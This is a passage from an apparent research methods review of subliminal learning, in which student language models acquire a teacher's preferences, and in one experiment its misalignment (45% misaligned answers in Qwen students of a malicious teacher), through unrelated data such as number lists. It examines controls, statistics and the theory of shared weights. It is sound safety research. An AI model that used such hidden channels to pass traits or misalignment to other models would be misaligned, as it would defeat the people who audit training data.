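Another possible cause is that only about half of the animal-trained Qwen students' answers were valid, compared with about 99% of the control students' answers. This could lower an animal's count even if its popularity had not otherwise changed.

A backwards result may also depend on one sentence in the teacher's prompt. In one of Kim and Choi's Llama experiments, a judge that preferred elephants to tigers seemed to push the student slightly towards tigers. The reversal did not appear when they stated the same preference in the judge's prompt with either of two other wordings. The original estimate had also narrowly missed statistical significance, so they did not treat the reversal as established. A researcher who tests each trait with a single prompt cannot separate the effect of the trait from the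 effect of the wording.

### What happens when only the successes are kept

Suppose that many traits each have a true rise of 2 points, measured with a standard error of 3 points. A researcher who keeps only the significant increases will keep traits with a measured rise of at least 5.9 points. About one trait in ten will pass, and the average measured rise among them will be about 7.3 points, more than three times the true value. Even if every measurement is reported honestly, the published average will be far too high because the researcher kept only traits whose measurements had large upward errors.

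The same bias arises when researchers choose traits for a follow-up experiment. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher's preference would pass through text that contradicted it. They state that they chose dolphins and eagles because the effects for those animals had been strong. Teachers that loved one of the animals paraphrased insults about it, and the students still came to prefer the animals, by 18.1 points for the dolphin and 12.8 for the eagle.

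Those effects are close to the original 19.1 and 11.1 points. If the first results had been mainly luck, the second set would probably have been smaller, so the effects for these two animals look real. The follow-up provides no evidence about animals with weaker effects, such as the owl, for which contradictory text might have blocked the transfer. Gisler and colleagues also report failed experiments with dog-loving and fly-loving teachers, which brings the total to four significant effects among seven animals.

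The remedy is to fix the list of traits before training any student, and then to report every trait on it. Zhao and Zhong did this when they studied teachers told to love two colours at once. Before training the students, they measured how similarly the model represented the two colours in each pair, randomly drew 50 pairs with similar representations and 50 with opposed ones, and fixed the order in which the prompt would name the colours. They replaced none of the pairs afterwards.

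Using a fixed random list can change the conclusion suggested by hand-picked examples, as an earlier set in the same paper shows. Each score is the average gain in an answer's log-probability over a control student whose teacher loved two unnamed colours. Gains are in nats, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. When a teacher loved red and scarlet, the two colours gained 8.2 nats on average. When it loved red and cerulean, a shade of blue, they gained 0.4. These examples suggest that two similar colours transfer far better than two opposed ones.

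Across the 100 random pairs, however, the average gain was 1.74 nats for similar colours and 1.67 for opposed ones. The gap was larger, 2.19 against 0.52, when each colour counted equally, so similar colours may have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the examples implied. Part of the contrast arose because Zhao and Zhong had picked scarlet and cerulean for how the model represented them, scarlet as especially similar to red and cerulean as especially opposed to it.

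A fixed list also lets researchers draw conclusions about a whole set of traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues do this by treating each animal or person as one repetition of the experiment, and they don't present any single one as a separate discovery. Kim and Choi show all 48 combinations in their design, including the negative estimates and the two they had excluded before applying any judge. Readers can then see how often transfer occurs, which they couldn't learn from a handful of successful traits.

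### When a neighbouring trait gains more

Even with a list of traits fixed in advance, experimenters still have to decide what counts as a success. For example, if a teacher loves emerald and its student comes to prefer green, they need a rule for whether the trait has transferred.

Zhao and Zhong study this with what they call a trait-transfer matrix. They made 30 teachers, each loving a different colour, and trained one student on each teacher's data. They then scored all 30 colours as possible answers for every student. Each entry in the matrix is

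SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log[p_after(z′)/p_before(z′)],

where z is the teacher's colour and z′ is the answer. Most studies measure only the diagonal, where z and z′ are the same colour. The spread to related colours mentioned earlier appears off the diagonal, where an emerald-loving teacher, for example, could raise "green" by more than "emerald".

Repeats of the exercise covered animals and cities, five models, and several kinds of carrier data, including code and solutions to maths problems. In 30 such experiments with 30 teachers each, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases (75%). In 508 of them, an answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of green, gained more than the trait did.

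These figures are less damaging to ordinary transfer experiments than they first appear. The teacher's trait gained more than all 29 competitors in about 25% of cases, compared with the 3% expected if gains were random. The 900 cases reuse the same traits and models, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that teachers transmit something specific, with a good deal of spillover into other traits.

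The spillover can be large enough to produce a false negative. One student was trained by a teacher that favoured vermilion, a shade of red. By the fiftieth training update, all four reddish answers had made similar gains. By the end, red had gained 10.9 nats over a control student and scarlet 6.2, but vermilion had gained only 0.16. A researcher who asked only about vermilion would have found almost no effect, even though the training had greatly changed the student's colour preferences.

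The scale can also change which answer wins. In the student of a teacher that preferred scarlet, red gained slightly more log-probability than scarlet, 11.4 nats against 11.0. But scarlet ended with 90% of the probability shared among the 30 colours and red with 9%, so scarlet would win by a count of answers. In the three experiments where Zhao and Zhong compared the measures, competitors beat the teacher's trait in 64 of 90 cases by log-probability gain and in 71 of 90 by final share, so the spillover is not a product of the logarithmic scale.

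Amjith and colleagues saw the same pattern in a newer Qwen model that handles both text and images. Among 30 possible answers, the teacher's trait gained the most over the untrained model in only 5 of 30 students, though it was in the top three for 18. "Hawk" tended to gain more than "eagle" in the students of eagle-loving teachers, and "scarlet" more than "crimson". When researchers name the trait in advance, they should therefore also decide whether success means the exact answer or any of a family of related ones, and they should score the related answers either way. Choosing dissimilar traits also makes it easier to check each student against the other students' traits.

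For a broad trait such as misalignment, experimenters have to choose which situations to test, because there is no list of neighbouring words to score. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* sorts questions by three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each teacher learned to misbehave on one combination of topic and task. Its students' misbehaviour carried over more strongly to other questions with the same task than to questions with the same topic. If a teacher gives bad medical advice, a test of financial advice will probably detect more of the transfer than a test of medical summaries.

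The choice of questions can also cause a floor effect, because some questions leave less room for bad behaviour than others. It is easier to give a plausible but harmful answer to a question about a risky investment than to a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. In the same paper, models directly trained to misbehave did so more often on questions that another model had rated as leaving more room. A low rate of bad behaviour may therefore be due as much to the choice of questions as to the student's disposition.

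Teachers with the same score may not have quite the same trait. In some of its experiments, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* trained students on the teacher's full set of token probabilities. In those experiments, teachers with similar preference scores passed on substantially different amounts of the preference, depending on how their training documents had expressed it.

### A preference or just an association

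The cat experiment described earlier suggested that a student can pick up a topic from its teacher but little of the teacher's liking for it. Comparing teachers that love the target, hate it or only think about it shows how far this holds for other traits.

Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from all three kinds of teacher, with owls and the colour crimson as targets. They then showed each student unrelated images and measured how far its internal representations had moved towards images of the target. The movement was similar for all three teachers, so it reflected the topic and not the attitude. The same students' written answers did reflect the attitude. Students of the owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite animal in 9% of answers, while students of the owl-hating teacher never did.

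Sampled answers, however, did not show the whole change. Even when asked for their favourite, students of the hating teachers gave the target, the owl, a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 nats higher than the untrained model did. This increase in probability, roughly 5-fold to 40-fold, shows that the association had transferred, but the starting probability was so low that the owl never appeared in the sampled answers (a floor effect).

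Another useful check for a preference is to ask the student the opposite question. Amjith and colleagues used students of cat-loving and cat-hating teachers to interpret the prompts for an image generator. With the cat-loving teacher's students, the share of pictures containing a cat rose by 16.5 points for prompts about a loved animal and by 25.2 points for prompts about a hated one. A liking for cats would be unlikely to produce more of them as the hated animal. The cat-hating teacher's students showed the same pattern more weakly, with rises of 7.8 and 15.1 points.

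The attitude was nevertheless detectable in the students' weights. Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the weight changes from training pointed towards each word's internal representation. When they measured this across all layers, "disgusting" came first for all 19 students of hating teachers and for none of the 30 students of loving teachers in their main set. The students had absorbed something negative that often did not show in their answers, so a student that does not express an attitude may still have received it.

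Kim and Choi ran a similar comparison with judges that only scored the student's lists of words or numbers. In six of their experiments, they changed the judge's sentence from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, or to a neutral statement that the judge had read about it. Students moved significantly towards the judge's animal in five experiments with the loving judge, three with the hating judge and two with the neutral one.

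The wording that mattered varied between experiments. In a Llama experiment with warblers and slugs, the relative probability of the two names differed between opposed students by about 5% under loving judges, 4% under neutral judges, and hardly at all under hating judges. In a Qwen experiment with otters and beavers, the difference was about 11% under hating judges, 8% under loving judges, and almost nothing under neutral judges. The judges' attitude seems to matter in the Llama experiment, but in the Qwen experiment a strong feeling of either kind had much the same effect.

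To isolate the attitude, Kim and Choi also wrote pairs of prompts that mention both animals and swap only the verbs. For example, "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." became "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." With these pairs, their emission measure, which captures the difference between the two judges' scores, was at most a fifth of what it had been when each prompt named a single animal. Most of the original signal had therefore come from which animal the prompt mentioned.

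## Control students and what each one rules out

Kim and Choi trained a Llama student by having it write number lists for a judge told to love elephants. On their test questions, the probability of "elephant" relative to "tiger" more than doubled. But a second student, trained from the same weights with a judge told to love tigers, shifted slightly further towards elephants. Almost all of the shift therefore came from the training itself, not the judge's favourite animal. If Kim and Choi had compared the first student only with the untrained model, they would have mistaken this shift for a large transfer of the judge's preference.

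The same thing happens when a teacher writes the data. Zhao and Zhong tracked the effective rank of the trait-transfer matrix for the students of their 30 colour-loving teachers. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the matrix. It was 1.09 after 43 of the 471 updates, so the students had all changed in nearly the same way, whatever colour their teacher loved. By the end of training it had risen to 4.74. Early in training, comparing a student with the untrained model would have measured little except the change that all the students shared.

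A control student can remove only the effects it shares with the student under study, so the choice of control determines which explanations an experiment can exclude.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | The student had the trait all along | Every side effect of training |
| Student trained on random data | Effects of training on this format | Habits of the model that wrote the real data |
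| Student of a neutral teacher | Effects of training on this model's ordinary output | Side effects of giving the teacher any trait at all |
| Student of a teacher with a different trait | Side effects that all such teachers have in common | Whether the target trait rose or the control's fell |
| Student of a different model | Effects of the prompts and of imitating a model in general | Every other difference between the two models |

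### Neutral teachers

The usual neutral teacher is the original model with no system prompt. Gisler and colleagues used this teacher for their paraphrases, and van der Weijden and colleagues used it for their number lists. It controls for the drift described above and can also rule out damage as an explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that longer training often strengthened the transferred preference but made small students worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students trained on the untuned model's numbers deteriorated by a similar amount without acquiring the preference, so general deterioration does not explain the preference. As a second control, the researchers generated uniformly random numbers that no model had written.

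However, an unprompted teacher differs from one prompted to love owls in more than its preference for owls. It also has no instruction to love anything or to "imbue" its answers with that love. Similarly, a teacher fine-tuned to have a trait has had training that the original model has not, and Tang and Yen's pilot showed how much that training can matter.

Researchers can make the neutral teacher more similar to the teacher with the trait. Zhao and Zhong did this with the unnamed-colours control mentioned earlier, whose teacher was told "You love two colors" but not which ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* does something similar with fine-tuned teachers. Its bear-loving teacher was trained on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention people's fondness for bears in passing. Its "placebo teacher" was trained the same way on documents of the same type, voice and length,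 but with a neutral detail in place of the bears, such as a lighthouse on a hockey team's badge. A list of about 800 animal-related terms and two rounds of checking by a language model kept animals out.

The unnamed-colours prompt still expresses a liking, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the particular colours. The placebo documents neither mention an animal nor express a liking, so a difference from the placebo control could come from either. The placebo control alone therefore can't show whether a preference transferred or just a topic.

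Teachers that only mention an animal are not reliably neutral either, as Kim and Choi's neutral judges showed. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) shows that fine-tuning also teaches a model the voice of its example answers, not just their content. Teachers trained to dislike an animal picked up words such as "unpleasant" and "avoid", while teachers trained only to mention one picked up words such as "reported" and "recorded". These habits did not depend on the animal and spread to the teachers' other outputs, where words in the dislike style appeared 1.7 to 2.3 times as often for Qwen and 1.3 to 1.5 times as often for Llama. A student could therefore differ from its control because it had picked up its teacher's tone.

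Even a well-matched control may end up with a different amount of training data. In one part of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, students wrote continuations of ordinary documents and learned from the teacher's token probabilities for them. The researchers excluded any continuation that mentioned the target animal or other animals. Students of animal-loving teachers wrote about the animal more as they came to prefer it, so the same filter removed about a quarter of their continuations but only about one in 25 of the controls'. The controls therefore learned from more text.

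The number of control students also matters. Zhao and Zhong compared all 100 of their two-colour students with a single control student. In 21 of the 100, both of the teacher's colours were less probable than in the control. Naming two colours may have caused this, or the control may by chance have given some of those colours unusually high probabilities, which would put the same error into every comparison involving them. The paper reports no significance tests on these pairs, partly for this reason.

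### Teachers with a different trait

The simplest way to match two prompts is to change only the name of the animal. If one teacher is prompted to love owls and the other to love wolves, both prompts push the teacher to work an animal into its answers. A difference in how often their students name owls must then depend on which animal was in the teacher's prompt.

Cloud and colleagues' Qwen experiment included control students whose teachers loved other animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not reproduce this control, reasoning that the original rates were close to zero for nearly all the animals. But it would have helped to explain the many invalid answers from students of animal-loving teachers. A comparison with students of an unprompted teacher cannot separate the effect of loving a particular animal from the effect of being told to love any animal. If a dog-loving teacher's students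 name dogs less often than an unprompted teacher's students do, students of a panda-loving teacher would show whether the drop is specific to the dog prompt.

A control taken from a different model, as in Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini with Kimi, GLM and Olmo, is much looser because the models differ in more than the trait being tested. To attribute the effect to one trait of the teacher, the researcher needs two versions of the same model, even when teacher and student come from different families. For such pairs, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* builds the placebo from the teacher's base model, so the treated student and its control learn from versions of the same model.

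### Using every student as a control for the others

When an experiment covers several traits, each student can serve as a different-trait control for the others. The study with the PolyPythias calibration curves turned this into a statistical test based on a confusion matrix, a table that compares the trait each student should have acquired with the traits it shows.

The researcher chooses N traits, builds a teacher for each, and trains one student on each teacher's data. Every student then takes the test for every trait, and the researcher subtracts the untrained model's score on that test. Each row of the table is a student and each column a trait, in the same order, so a student's score for its own teacher's trait lies on the diagonal. The model for the score of student i on trait j is

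yᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + γdᵢⱼ + noise.

Here μ is the overall level, rᵢ is how far student i scores above or below the other students across all traits, and cⱼ is how far trait j scores above or below the other traits across all students. dᵢⱼ equals 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra amount by which students show their own teacher's trait. The column effect cⱼ absorbs any change that training on numbers causes in every student, such as a greater fondness for dragons, and the row effect rᵢ absorbs any increase in one student's tendency to show traits in general.

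Suppose an experiment with three traits gives these increases, in percentage points:

| | Trait A | Trait B | Trait C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of teacher A | **30** | 4 | 2 |
| Student of teacher B | 6 | **12** | 3 |
| Student of teacher C | 5 | 2 | **7** |

The diagonal cells average 16.3 and the other six average 3.7. When the table is complete, the fitted γ equals the difference between these averages, 12.7 points.

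The untrained model's scores don't affect this result, because the test compares students with one another. Subtracting a different baseline from a column shifts every cell in that column by the same amount, which changes the column effect but not γ.

A three-by-three table gives a rather imprecise estimate of γ. It has nine cells and six unknown quantities, which leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 2 to 23 points. Using two traits would leave no degrees of freedom, and using five would leave 15.

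The experimenter applied the test to the business, politics and entertainment traits, using steered teachers and students built on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The carrier data came from 10,000 questions, each with two existing answers. For each question, the experimenter measured how much the steering raised each answer's probability, then trained the student to prefer the answer whose probability rose more.

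The behavioural scores, from a text classifier, gave a γ of 0.149 (95% interval 0.061 to 0.238), so the students showed their own teacher's trait more than the row and column effects would predict. Measurements of activity inside the models gave a γ of 0.284, with a much wider interval (0.028 to 0.540).

The behavioural interval is probably too narrow. Its width implies that the fit treated individual test outputs as separate observations, whereas the internal interval has the width expected from nine cells. Repeated tests of one student give a better estimate of that student's score, but they don't show how much the score would vary between training runs. Both results support transfer, but with less certainty than the behavioural figures suggest. γ also doesn't show that the data were clean, because a teacher that loves entertainment may have favoured answers that mentioned films.

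The test also averages over traits, so a γ of 12.7 could come from three moderate effects or one very large one. The full table should therefore appear beside it. The noise is unlikely to be independent when some traits are related. After Zhao and Zhong removed row and column averages from their 30-trait tables, the off-diagonal cells for related traits still exceeded those for unrelated traits in all 30 experiments. If crimson and scarlet are both on the list, a crimson-loving teacher that raises "scarlet" will raise an off-diagonal cell and so reduce γ, even though the transfer is real.

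Testing 20 students for 20 traits each takes 400 tests. An incomplete design reduces this number by testing each student for only some of the traits. In a cyclic version with five tests per student, the first student takes tests 1 to 5, the second takes tests 2 to 6, and so on, returning to test 1 after test 20. This takes 100 tests. The design must keep every diagonal cell, and the remaining cells must link all the students and traits well enough to separate the row effects from the column effects. The researcher should check both requirements before running any tests.

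Incomplete designs reduce testing but not training, because each teacher still needs a student. They help little with favourite animals, since one set of answers already shows how often the student named each animal. They are more useful when each trait needs its own long test, as blackmail does.

The experimenter also recommends training a student on data from a teacher with no trait, but leaving that student out of the fit because it has no diagonal cell. The student is still important for interpreting γ, as explained below.

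### Pairing runs that differ only in the judge

Differences between training runs can hide a small trait signal. Kim and Choi reduce this problem by training students in pairs that start from the same weights and share the same prompts and seed. Each student in a pair has its own judge, and the two judges prefer different animals, such as sloths and lemurs.

Their outcome measure is a preference margin. Across 40 test items, they take the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second and average the differences. If ΔB₁ is the change in this margin for the student whose judge prefers the first animal, and ΔB₂ the change for the other student, then

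shared movement = (ΔB₁ + ΔB₂)/2,

transfer = (ΔB₁ − ΔB₂)/2.

Anything that pushes both students equally cancels out of the second formula. The result is half the gap between the students, and it is positive if each has moved towards its own judge's animal relative to the other. This works even when the shared movement is large, which matters because its spread was up to 8.5 times the trait signal.

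One Llama experiment with number lists shows both shared movement and transfer. Over eight pairs of students, the margin fell by an average of 0.595 under the sloth-loving judge and 0.772 under the lemur-loving judge. Both groups therefore moved towards lemurs. The shared movement was −0.683, the average of the two changes, and the transfer was +0.089, half the difference between them. Compared with the untrained model, a student of the sloth-loving judge would seem to have learned the opposite of its judge's preference. The paired comparison shows that the judge reduced the student's movement towards lemurs.

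The effect is modest. At the end of training, the probability of "sloth" relative to "lemur" was about 19% higher in the first group than in the second. That ratio compares names in a fixed sentence, so it does not mean that 19% more of the students' answers changed.

The pairing is exact only at the start. After the first update, the two students write slightly different lists, so the judges score different material and the runs drift apart. The measured transfer therefore includes every effect of swapping the judge, including these later differences. This makes it the right quantity for testing whether the judge's preference matters, but less suitable for identifying which step produced the effect.

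Gisler and colleagues instead pair the students' answers by question. For each of 50 questions, they calculate the difference between the trait teacher's student and the control, then average the differences. Some wordings make any student more likely to answer "dolphin", and comparing answers to the same question keeps this from adding to the noise. This doesn't account for differences between training runs, which Kim and Choi's method addresses.

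### Taking the trait out of the reward

Kim and Choi then changed the reward itself. During training, both judges scored every list the student wrote. The researchers split each score into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed:

c = (own judge's score + other judge's score)/2,

s = (own judge's score − other judge's score)/2.

Each student was trained on the reward c + αs, where c is the average of the two judges' scores and s is the difference between the student's own judge's score and that average. With α = 1, the reward is the student's own judge's score. With α = 0, both students in a pair receive the average, which removes the judges' disagreement. This takes out a few per cent of the variation in the reward and keeps the part that teaches the student to write valid lists. Shuffling the scores would also have blocked the trait, but it would have stopped the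 student from learning to write valid lists.

They ran this on two Llama experiments with sloths and lemurs, using eight pairs of students for each setting.

| Judge and carrier | Transfer with normal reward | Transfer with judges' difference removed | Transfer with judges' difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge, invented words | +0.073 | −0.034 | +0.118 |
| Prompted judge, numbers | +0.089 | +0.004 | +0.045 |

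Removing the difference lowered transfer significantly in both cases. The students still moved nearly as far from their starting behaviour as before and produced valid lists just as often, so weaker training does not explain the drop.

This is strong evidence that the judges' disagreement carried the trait, though part of the result follows from the design. Once both students in a pair have the same reward, their expected difference is zero because nothing systematic distinguishes them. The intervention is therefore most useful as a check on the whole procedure. If transfer had still appeared, the researchers would have had to look for a mistake, such as a difference in how they started or measured the two runs. The intervention also gives a sense of how large the noise is, since the −0.034 in the first experiment arose with no trait left to transfer.

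In a harder test that doubled the difference between the judges, transfer rose in one experiment and fell in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. The intervention supports the claim that transfer requires the difference, but not that a larger difference produces more transfer.

### When the control moves the result

When the control student has a different trait, a large difference between the two students can arise because one gained the target trait or because the control lost it, even if the students are carefully paired.

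A control student can name the owl less often just because answers compete. Suppose students normally name the owl in 10% of answers and the wolf in 10%. A wolf-loving teacher raises the wolf to 55% in its student, leaving the other animals to share 45% of answers instead of 90%, and the owl falls to 5%. If an owl-loving teacher's student still names the owl in 10% of answers, that rate hasn't risen, but it is twice the control's rate. In this simple case, the researcher could exclude wolf answers and compare the owl's share of the rest, which would show no difference. But training can also lower the rate of a particular answer directly, and excluding wolf answers wouldn't correct for that.

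Kim and Choi rescored all twelve of their animal names in the trained students and found a contrast that came from the control's animal. In the experiment with fine-tuned Qwen judges and numbers, the two animals were the warbler and the slug, and the difference between the students was larger for the warbler than for any other name in all eight pairs. In the experiment with prompted judges, the two animals were the elephant and the tiger, and the tiger stood out from the ten unrelated animals while the elephant did not. This second experiment had passed their test for transfer from judges that preferred elephants to tigers, but the result may come entirely from the tiger-loving judge, or the elephant-loving judge may have made its student less inclined towards tigers.

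A contrast between two students is even harder to interpret when it has the wrong sign. *The Balloon Effect* compares students of teachers with opposite preferences between two animals, after holding fixed the number values that carried the preference. For the raven and the snail, the students still differed, but in the opposite direction from their teachers. The effect was −0.28, −0.40 and −0.14 in three training runs on one dataset, and −0.21 and −0.12 on two others. The consistency suggests that something about the teachers still affected the students. But a two-student contrast doesn't show whether the preference for ravens fell in the raven-loving teacher's student or rose in the other teacher's student.

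Adding a student of a neutral teacher answers the objection, because it divides the contrast into two parts:

target student − different-trait student = (target student − neutral student) + (neutral student − different-trait student).

The first part is the gain in the target trait, and the second is the loss in the control. The same division works for γ. In the invented three-trait example, suppose a neutral student's scores rose by 6, 4 and 3 points, an average of 4.3. The diagonal average of 16.3 is then 12 points above the neutral student, and the off-diagonal average of 3.7 is only 0.7 points below it, so nearly all of γ is a real gain. If the neutral student had instead risen by 25, 10 and 5 points, an average of 13.3, γ would still be 12.7, but only 3 points would be gain and the other 9.7 would come from students scoring below the neutral student on one another's traits.

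The objection is weak when the target trait is rare in neutral students and common in the target student. A trait that neutral students show 1% of the time can fall by at most 1 percentage point in the control, so that fall cannot explain a contrast of 30 points. This limit does not apply on a log-odds scale, where a fall from 1% to 0.01% is very large, so the neutral control matters there even for rare traits.

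The neutral student cannot replace the different-trait student, because its teacher was not given a trait and so it does not share the side effects of that change. An experiment that can train three students per seed should therefore include both controls, as Tang and Yen did by adding an unmodified teacher to their pair of teachers with opposed traits.

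## Shared pretraining as an alternative explanation

Comparing a student with a control student can rule out explanations based on what the two students share, but not those based on what the student shares with its teacher. In most experiments so far, the student and teacher began as the same pretrained model, and that shared origin could explain a positive result in two different ways.

When teacher and student start from identical weights, training on the teacher's outputs can make the student more like the teacher, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. This transfer is real, but it may not occur between unrelated models. Alternatively, the student may already have the trait from pretraining, and fine-tuning may only bring it out. Or its pretraining text may have described the teacher, so that fine-tuning on data in the teacher's style is enough to bring out the rest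 of the teacher's character. Using a teacher from another model family rules out shared weights as the explanation, but not necessarily prior knowledge.

### How unrelated data can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues supported their number experiments with a theorem about shared initialisation, and its core takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let f(θ) be the list of scores that a model with weights θ gives to the possible outputs on the training prompts. The teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. To first order,

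f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jd,

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each score changes per unit change in each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and learns by reducing half the squared distance between its scores and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss at θ₀ is −JᵀJd, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

Δ = ηJᵀJd.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

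d·Δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap between the student's first step and the teacher's change is a squared length, which cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from that change, whatever the prompts are about. The overlap is zero only when Jd = 0, meaning the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these prompts. Most students are trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled, not on its full scores. The usual loss then puts another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the overlap still cannot be negative on average.

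A student can move closer to its teacher overall while moving away from it on a particular trait. Suppose the teacher and student each have two weights, a and b, which start at zero, and the only output on the training data is a + b. The teacher changes a to 0.2 and leaves b alone. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's first step takes both of its weights to 0.1. Its output now matches the teacher's, so training stops. If the trait depends on a alone, half of it has transferred. But if the trait is a − 2b, the teacher's score has risen by 0.2 while the student's has fallen by 0.1.

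The argument therefore guarantees something about the trait only if d points towards the trait. This is true in the case the theorem covers, where a single small gradient step on the trait produced the teacher.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Real experiments break several of these conditions. Zhang and Chen (2026) give the JᵀJd form of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* and stress that it holds only near the starting weights and only for the first step. In their small networks, increasing the change in the teacher improved the student's performance up to a point, because it made the teacher easier to distinguish from the starting model. Beyond that point, larger changes made the student worse, because J changes as the weights move.

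They also built a case in which the data barely reveal the teacher's change. They trained networks to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then made a teacher from each by retraining a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the original weights and learned only from the teacher's digit scores. A narrow fully connected student picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion rate (standard error 16 points), and two small convolutional students picked up almost none. So shared starting weights aren't sufficient for transfer, and a null result between identical models may only mean that the carrier data did not expose the trait.

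Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed small digit-recognition networks through later training steps and found that the updates stayed weakly aligned with the trait, though the alignment was noisy from step to step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this by splitting each update into a part that always helps, which accumulates, and two parts that act like noise. They assume that the noise averages to zero, though their measurements also show a noisy but persistently positive alignment.

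The choice of optimiser is a more awkward problem. Blank and colleagues found that language-model students trained with plain gradient descent imitated the numbers about as well as other students but did not acquire the trait. The trait appeared reliably with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Full fine-tuning also failed to produce the preference in any of their three models, while LoRA succeeded. The guarantee applies to plain gradient descent, and with Adam's rescaling the overlap could in principle be negative. The argument gives only the direction of one step, which is evidently not enough to explain why a student says "owl".

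The derivation also has a gap for the most common kind of teacher, a model with a system prompt. This teacher has the same weights as the student, so d is zero and the derivation does not literally apply. Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account would close the gap if a prompt acts like a fixed vector added to a layer. Adding such a vector has the same effect as changing a bias weight, so the prompt would act like a small d.

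### What happens when the weights differ

Suppose the student starts as a different model, with scores h on the same prompts and its own Jacobian K. Its first step on the teacher's data is

ηKᵀ[f(θ₀) − h + Jd].

The term f(θ₀) − h is the difference between the two unmodified models, and it is usually much larger than the effect of the trait. A control student trained on the unmodified teacher's data has the same term, so subtracting the control leaves ηKᵀJd. Because K and J now belong to different models, the effect on the trait could be positive or negative. The two models may also have different numbers of weights, in which case d has no meaning for the student.

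*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this point intuitively by treating the teacher as roughly a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in its numbers. A student with the same weights can map that shift back to the same preference, while one with different weights would map it to something else.

The clearest evidence comes from small networks. Li and colleagues used a network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student classified 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5%, about chance, when it did not. When the shared layers were frozen so that only the extra outputs could be trained, accuracy was 8.4%, the same as without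 training.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, narrow down which parts of the student have to match the teacher. They gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers, added or removed a layer, or replaced most of the network with a convolutional one. Given enough extra outputs, transfer survived in a weaker form as long as the final layers, which turn internal activity into outputs, matched the teacher's. Randomising the final layer for digits brought the student down to chance, because training on the extra outputs never adjusts that layer. The failure in Li and colleagues' experiment may have come from mismatched final layers rather than from different weights in general. It is unclear how closely the final layers of two separately trained language models match in this sense, so different weights make this kind of transfer less likely but not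 impossible.

### Varying the relation between the models

Researchers can test the role of shared weights in language models by choosing pairs that share progressively less.

| Teacher and student | Identical starting weights | Same pretraining text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Yes | Yes | The number-sequence protocol |
| Same design, different seed | No | Yes, in a different order | PolyPythias |
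| Different sizes from one developer | No | Probably much of it | Kim and Choi's larger judges |
| Models from different developers | No | Some of it | Qwen teacher, Gemma student |

The bottom row of the table has the most data. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) crossed owl-loving teachers with students across three model families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences. For each student, the researchers kept the 10,000 whose probability under that student rose most with the owl prompt added. This selection should favour transfer. The table gives the share of answers naming the owl.

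| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **10.4%** | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | **6.8%** | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | **29.3%** |

The same-family cells average 15.5% and the others 1.4%. This layout is the same as the confusion matrix in the section on controls, but with models in place of traits, so the 14-point difference is the γ for sharing a model. This γ allows for the possibility that one model is a better teacher or a more susceptible student in general. Much of the difference comes from Gemma, and the Llama rate varied widely between runs.

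Weak data do not explain most of the low rates. In five of the six cross-family pairs, the selected sequences had a stronger owl signal, measured in the student before training, than the sequences selected for the same student from its own family's teacher. But the untrained Qwen and Llama models already named the owl about 1% of the time. Without a control student for each pair, the 2.1% rate for Qwen students of the Gemma teacher could be either a small transfer or an effect of training on Gemma's numbers.

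Liu and colleagues repeated the design with a teacher prompted to be malicious. Qwen students gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher and under 1% of the time after learning from a Llama or Gemma teacher. The comparison is uninformative for Llama students, because they gave misaligned answers only 0.8% of the time even after learning from a Llama teacher.

Kim and Choi found a similar drop when the teacher only scored the student's work. They replaced each student's judge with one from the other family in all 46 testable combinations, and none met their criterion for transfer. The average effect, measured as half the difference in log-odds between paired students, fell from 0.016 to 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005). The top of that interval is about a third of the original effect, so the data are consistent with weak transfer or none. The drop was clear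 when they gave more weight to combinations with more precise estimates, but its interval just included zero when they weighted all combinations equally.

Judges from another family still favoured their animal, but they did so by giving higher scores to different lists. Their score differences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the student's own judges, so the lists they favoured were not the ones that would have changed this student's preference.

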